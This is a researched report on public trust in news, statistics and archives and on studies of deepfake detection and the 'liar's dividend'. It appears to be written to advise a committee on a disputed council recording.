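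Polls about trust in the news don't measure whether people believe genuine recordings, though commentators often cite them as proof that people no longer do. Someone can think a newspaper unfair and still accept that its photographs are real. Trust in the news, official statistics and archives can rise or fall separately, as can belief in a particular video.

### Trust in the news

Gallup has the longest American series on trust in the news media. It asks how much trust people have in newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025) reports that between 68% and 72% expressed confidence in the 1970s, 53% in 1997, 44% in 2004 and 28% in September 2025.

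A year later the figure was back up to 33%. Most of the rise came from Republicans, according to *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026). *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reported that trust rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans and slipped from 51% to 50% among Democrats. If about 28% of adults are Republicans, their change alone adds four points to the national figure.

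The result depends heavily on the answers a pollster offers. In *The Public's Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026), the polling firm SSRS reports that in March 2026 only 15% of Americans said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the mass media, while 37% chose "some". Gallup offers no such middle answer, so the difference between the SSRS and Gallup figures doesn't show that confidence collapsed or recovered.

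Trust in news has been steadier outside the United States. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, 40% of people across 48 markets agreed they could trust most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years.

### Trust in official statistics

Two series of surveys track Americans' views of federal statistics, such as the unemployment rate and the population count. In one, the research organisation NORC asks people whether they "tend to trust" these statistics or tend not to. NORC's *Understanding Federal Data Use to Inform Investments in Federal Statistics* (2026) reports that 55% to 57% tended to trust them in June and August 2025, and 49% to 51% from December to February. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* reports 51% in September 2026 and says the difference from June 2025 could be due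 to chance.

SSRS asked a similar question, and the figure fell from 53% in June 2025 to 47% in March 2026. Each survey included about 1,030 people, so chance alone would rarely produce a six-point drop. Together, the two series suggest a small decline.

People distrust federal statistics less than the headline figure implies. In the 2026 SSRS survey, 53% tended not to trust them, but only 25% disagreed that they are generally accurate, and another 33% neither agreed nor disagreed. People had to choose between trust and distrust on the first question, so many with no firm opinion were probably counted as distrustful. On the stricter scale, 20% had confidence in federal statistics and 10% in the federal government, so many people seem to distinguish the figures from the politicians who quote them.

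People express less trust when questions mention the government. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the share of respondents with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information fell from 25% in 2024 to 15% for jobs and unemployment, and from 21% to 12% for the environment. Only 34% had that much trust in official certifications of election results (AP-NORC, 2026).

NORC found that 73% of people who use federal data at least every three months tend to trust them, compared with 51% of other adults. Using the data may build trust, but people who already trusted the data may also be more willing to use them, so the comparison does not show that teaching the public about statistics would raise trust.

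The committee should also expect doubts about its own surveys. Verasight's *Fewer than a third of Americans trust public polling* (2026) reports that 29% of adults trust polls, 33% distrust them and 33% are neutral. All the respondents had joined a survey panel, so the rest of the public may well trust polls less.

### Trust in archives, libraries and museums

In February 2026 Murray and Sternfeld wrote that the public was losing trust in digital content from news and social media, but that this scepticism "has not yet encroached upon heritage repositories". They gave no source for the claim.

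The closest evidence supports them. The American Alliance of Museums' *Tracking Trust in Museums* (2026) is part of a series that has asked American adults since 2021 to rate sources of information from 0 to 10. According to Hyperallergic's *Trust in US Museums Grows Across Party Lines, Survey Finds*, public libraries tied with friends for first place in January 2026, museums came just behind, and trust in museums had grown among supporters of both parties.

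The Alliance represents museums, and archives differ from both museums and lending libraries. Many people have borrowed a library book, but few have requested records from an archive. People who rate an institution highly also might not believe a particular letter from its collection, especially one that embarrassed their party. Researchers could test this by showing people the same genuine letter from 1987, telling some that it came from an archive and others that it came from a social media account, and warning half of each group about AI forgeries.

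AI has already caused some distrust of archives. The Red Cross, for example, has had to tell researchers that a chatbot invented the documents they suspected it of hiding. These researchers doubt the archive's openness rather than the authenticity of its records.

Archives could also lose trust by using AI themselves. NEMO's *US survey explores museum visitors' attitudes towards AI* reports that more than 70% of museum visitors did not want AI to write exhibition text, and nearly half wanted the museum to tell them every time it used AI to generate content. If an archive publishes descriptions without saying that AI wrote them, people might trust the genuine records they describe less.

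### Recognising a genuine video

Trust surveys ask about institutions in general. To learn whether people believe genuine recordings, researchers have to show them some.

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested 2,215 people on speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In one experiment, participants saw 16 real speeches and 16 fabricated ones, and knew that half were fake. They correctly identified the real videos 85% of the time and the fake videos 87% of the time. With only a transcript, they were right 57% of the time, not much better than guessing, so how the speakers looked and sounded helped participants more than the words did.

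Even so, people mistook about one in seven real videos for fakes. In a later experiment, the researchers varied the share of fabricated speeches from 20% to 80%. This had no significant effect on how well people told real from fake, at least within a single session.

These results come from an earlier generation of fakes. When the researchers used 2023 software to imitate the presidents' voices, participants caught only 72% of the fakes. Current video generators leave fewer clues, and once viewers can't find flaws in fakes, the absence of flaws is no longer a reason to believe a real video. Most people have also heard the two presidents speak for hours, but have no similar memory of Councillor Reed.

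Party loyalty also affects these judgments. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that deepfakes deceived people about as well as false text or audio did. But when participants had to sort real videos from fake ones, they often mistook a real video for a deepfake if it showed a leading politician from their own party in a scandal. Informing people about deepfakes, or reminding them to think about accuracy, sometimes reduced the deepfakes' effects, but only somewhat.

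So if the 2019 recording embarrasses Reed, her party's supporters may be the quickest to call it fake, even before she does.

### Does crying "deepfake" work?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. They predicted that this benefit would grow as the public learned about deepfakes, because such denials would sound more plausible.

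*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five studies of more than 15,000 American adults, run between 2020 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal, such as a politician's offensive remarks about race or gender. Some then saw a response in which the politician called the story misleading or a deepfake, and added that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. Others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

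The false claim helped politicians when the scandal appeared as text. In one study, 44% of people who had only read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the false claim. The claim worked even on people who supported the other party. When the scandal appeared on video, the claim made no significant difference in most tests.

The researchers tested two versions of the lie. One stressed that misinformation is everywhere, and the other accused political opponents of a smear. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, summarizes the results. Both versions worked against text. Against video, the first worked no better than saying nothing, while the second showed some signs of working.

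False claims that real videos were deepfakes may have failed because people believe what they see. But Grohmann and colleagues point out that participants found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have encountered before. The studies also ended in 2022, when few people had seen convincing AI video. In their latest study, Schiff and colleagues noticed hints that false deepfake claims could become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grew.

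### A second test with video

Grohmann and colleagues therefore repeated the test in early 2024 with videos participants were unlikely to know. They showed Germans a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring and pausing as they spoke. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

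| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The politicians who lied got clearly better leadership ratings than those who apologised. The lie also made people more likely to think the video was manipulated. On that scale 4 means "undecided", so for the second politician the lie moved people from leaning towards genuine to undecided, which may be enough for a liar.

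The size of the benefit from lying is hard to judge, because apologising could itself have lowered the ratings and the experiment had no group that read no statement. If such a group would have rated the first politician's leadership at 4.3, the lie gained almost nothing and the apology lowered the rating by more than a point. If the group would have given a rating of 3.0, the lie raised the rating by nearly the whole difference between the two responses. The experiment does show that a politician choosing between the two responses would do better by lying.

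A further analysis suggests that doubt about the video explained only a small part of the liars' advantage over the apologisers. Of their 1.22-point lead, 0.20 points, about a sixth, came from the belief that the video was manipulated. The rest may have come from the apology's admission of guilt or the confidence of a flat denial. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it depends on assumptions about what causes what.

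The sample was small and unusual. Of the 226 people who finished, the researchers dropped 44, mostly for careless answers by their account, leaving 182. About 63% were students, and the average age was 30. The comparison between the two groups is still fair because the researchers assigned the statements at random, but the result may not carry over to older people or to voters who know the politician. The German participants also had no party loyalty to an American state legislator. Loyal voters might accept the lie more readily, and opponents might reject it.

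Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the groups, though a study of 182 people could easily miss a small effect. Schiff and colleagues also found no fall in trust. Participants who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and people who already distrusted the media may have been more likely to suspect a fake. No one tested the effect of repeated claims, and a politician who calls every embarrassing video a deepfake might eventually stop being believed.

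Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that a fact-check can eliminate the liar's dividend. That is encouraging for an archive that can produce the original quickly, though the people who most need the fact-check may never read it or may distrust whoever wrote it.

### Warnings, labels and credentials

Warning people about fakes can also lower their belief in genuine material. In an invented example, people believe 80% of genuine videos and 40% of fake ones. After a warning, they believe 65% of the genuine videos and 25% of the fakes. They are more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart, because the gap is still 40 points.

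Whether such a warning is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are. If 95 of 100 videos are genuine, the warning makes people reject about 14 more genuine videos and less than one more fake.

In experiments that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reported in 2022, warnings about deepfakes made people disbelieve political videos in general, including real ones, without improving their ability to spot fakes. Grohmann and colleagues cite two further studies in which awareness of misinformation made people find accurate information less credible.

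Labels on particular items can also make people doubt accurate content. In experiments with nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons, published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Many participants assumed that AI had written the whole article, so a clearer label might do less harm. An archive that labels a genuine recording "AI-enhanced" because software removed some hiss could lead people to doubt the words as well.

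A label can also change how people see items without one. Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people found the unmarked false ones more believable, presumably because they assumed someone had checked them. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, that effect disappeared and even reversed. The reversal gives some support to the worry that people would doubt old, unsigned material if credentials became common, but it was slight, and the experiment used headlines, not archive photographs.

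In a closer test of Content Credentials, published in 2023, Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in Britain and the United States a social media feed with details of each item's origin and edits. The details often helped people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when the edit history revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the display marked the information as incomplete or invalid, some participants disbelieved honest pictures too. Many confused the credibility of the credential with that of the picture.

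That confusion matters because authentic files often fail these checks, for example after a website compresses them. A warning that the credential is "invalid" could do more harm than having no credential. The committee should ask for a display that shows what failed, such as "This copy has changed since the newspaper signed it", with a link to the original.

Few people may see these displays, because platforms show credentials inconsistently. Laboratory results also come from people whose attention has just been drawn to a label. Someone scrolling past a news clip on a phone may not notice the label, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

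### Real footage called fake

Public figures have used the deepfake defence outside experiments. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. After officials had told a reporter that a contractor was doing maintenance, President Trump said the video was probably AI-generated. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

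That same week the US government released footage of a strike on a boat that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister called the video AI-generated. Reuters ran an initial check and found no evidence of manipulation, and members of Congress later watched unedited footage of the operation.

In both cases outsiders had evidence besides the video. The White House's earlier explanation made the president's denial hard to believe, and the American government had its own records of the strike. A bystander who films a leak at the reactor may have neither kind of evidence. Authenticating a video can also leave much unsettled. In the case of the boat, it established that the strike happened, but not what the boat was carrying or whether the attack was lawful.

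A genuine recording can lose credibility without anyone lying. Chatbots have misidentified real footage, as Grok did with a police video of a London rally, and a user who repeats the mistake may sincerely believe it.

These cases show that people make false claims of fakery, but not how often audiences believe them. Schiff and colleagues' laboratory at Purdue University keeps a database of political deepfakes. A similar list of genuine recordings that someone called fake, with the date of each claim and any polling about it, would help researchers find out whether the tactic is spreading and whether it works.

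### Is AI to blame for falling trust?

Most of the decline in trust in the American media came before generative AI. Gallup's measure of that trust had fallen to 34% by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and was 33% four years later. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that average confidence in American institutions has stayed below 30% for five years in a row. The first poll in that period also came before ChatGPT.

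A flat line does not prove that AI had no effect, since trust might have recovered without it. Projecting the earlier trend can't show what would have happened without AI, because the series moves too erratically. Gallup's figure fell from 45% in 2018 to 34% in 2022, and at that rate it would have reached 23% in 2026. Comparing the actual figure with that projection would give the absurd result that AI had raised trust in the media by ten points.

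Politics explains more of the change in trust. Republicans' trust nearly tripled in a year when AI video became more convincing, and better fakes are unlikely to have caused that increase. The change of government alone doesn't explain the rebound either, because a Republican president was already in office when their trust stood at 8%.

Political events may also have contributed to the decline in trust in federal statistics. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and alleged, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) includes a collection of the press coverage. Agencies had already removed thousands of web pages earlier that year, and a long government shutdown in the autumn delayed many releases. We cannot tell from the timing which of these events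 mattered most. Trust was still high in NORC's August reading, which suggests the firing did not cause an immediate collapse.

Some of the alarm also seems overstated. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 49% of Americans said factual information is easy to find, a share little changed since 2024.

The case for blaming AI rests on experiments rather than news polls. The polls measure whether people think journalists are fair and accurate, and someone could give the same answer every year while becoming much less willing to believe a video. The experiments measure that willingness directly, and they suggest that falsely calling a genuine recording a deepfake can weaken belief in it even while trust in the media stays the same. Barari and colleagues' results suggest that AI and politics also act together, because the possibility of a deepfake gives partisans a respectable reason to reject content they already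 disliked.

The polls give little reason to blame AI for the long decline in trust, though the experiments do justify worrying about individual disputes. To find out whether belief in genuine recordings is falling, researchers would need to ask new samples of people the same questions about similar authentic clips every year. The clips would have to be new each time, because familiar ones are easier to believe.

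### When doubt is reasonable

A denial is some evidence that a video is fake, but usually less than it seems. Suppose that one in 50 embarrassing videos of politicians is fake, and that every politician shown in a fake denies it, as do 20% of those shown in a genuine video. Out of 5,000 such videos, politicians would deny all 100 fakes and 980 of the genuine ones. A denial therefore raises the chance that a video is fake from 2% to about 9%.

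If lying becomes so routine that 80% of people caught in genuine videos deny them, there will be 3,920 false denials, and the chance that a denial is true will fall to about 2.5%. People who reasoned this way would give denials less weight as they became more common. Real people may instead conclude that nothing can be trusted.

Doubt is more reasonable when someone can say what is wrong with a record. If Reed points out that the recording mentions an official who had not yet taken the job, the committee should investigate. If she says only that nobody can tell what is real any more, she has given no reason to doubt this recording in particular, since the same remark would apply to one that supported her.

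Whether to believe a recording also depends on the evidence supporting it. An anonymous clip with no original file, no second camera and no known witness deserves caution, particularly if it appears two days before an election. The council's recording is much stronger evidence, because the archive can show who has held it and the clerk's minutes describe the same meeting. Someone who still rejects it should be able to explain how a forger also altered the minutes and the web archive's copy of them.

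Doubt about official statistics can be reasonable too. The American Statistical Association reported in November 2026 that response rates to federal household surveys fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2013, and by 2.5 points a year over the next decade. For a federal survey of energy use in commercial buildings, the response rate dropped from 91.8% in 1979 to 54.7% in 2018. If the owners who stopped responding use more energy than those who still respond, the estimates will be too low. This possible bias is a reason to widen the margin of error or look for other data, but it is not evidence that officials invented the figures.

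The committee cannot force anyone to believe the recording, but it can make unreasonable doubt harder to sustain. It could release the recording of the full meeting instead of a 20-second clip, and invite Reed to choose an expert to examine the original file. It should also say plainly that part of her sentence is inaudible. If the committee hid that gap and Reed's expert found it, listeners would have a good reason to doubt the rest.
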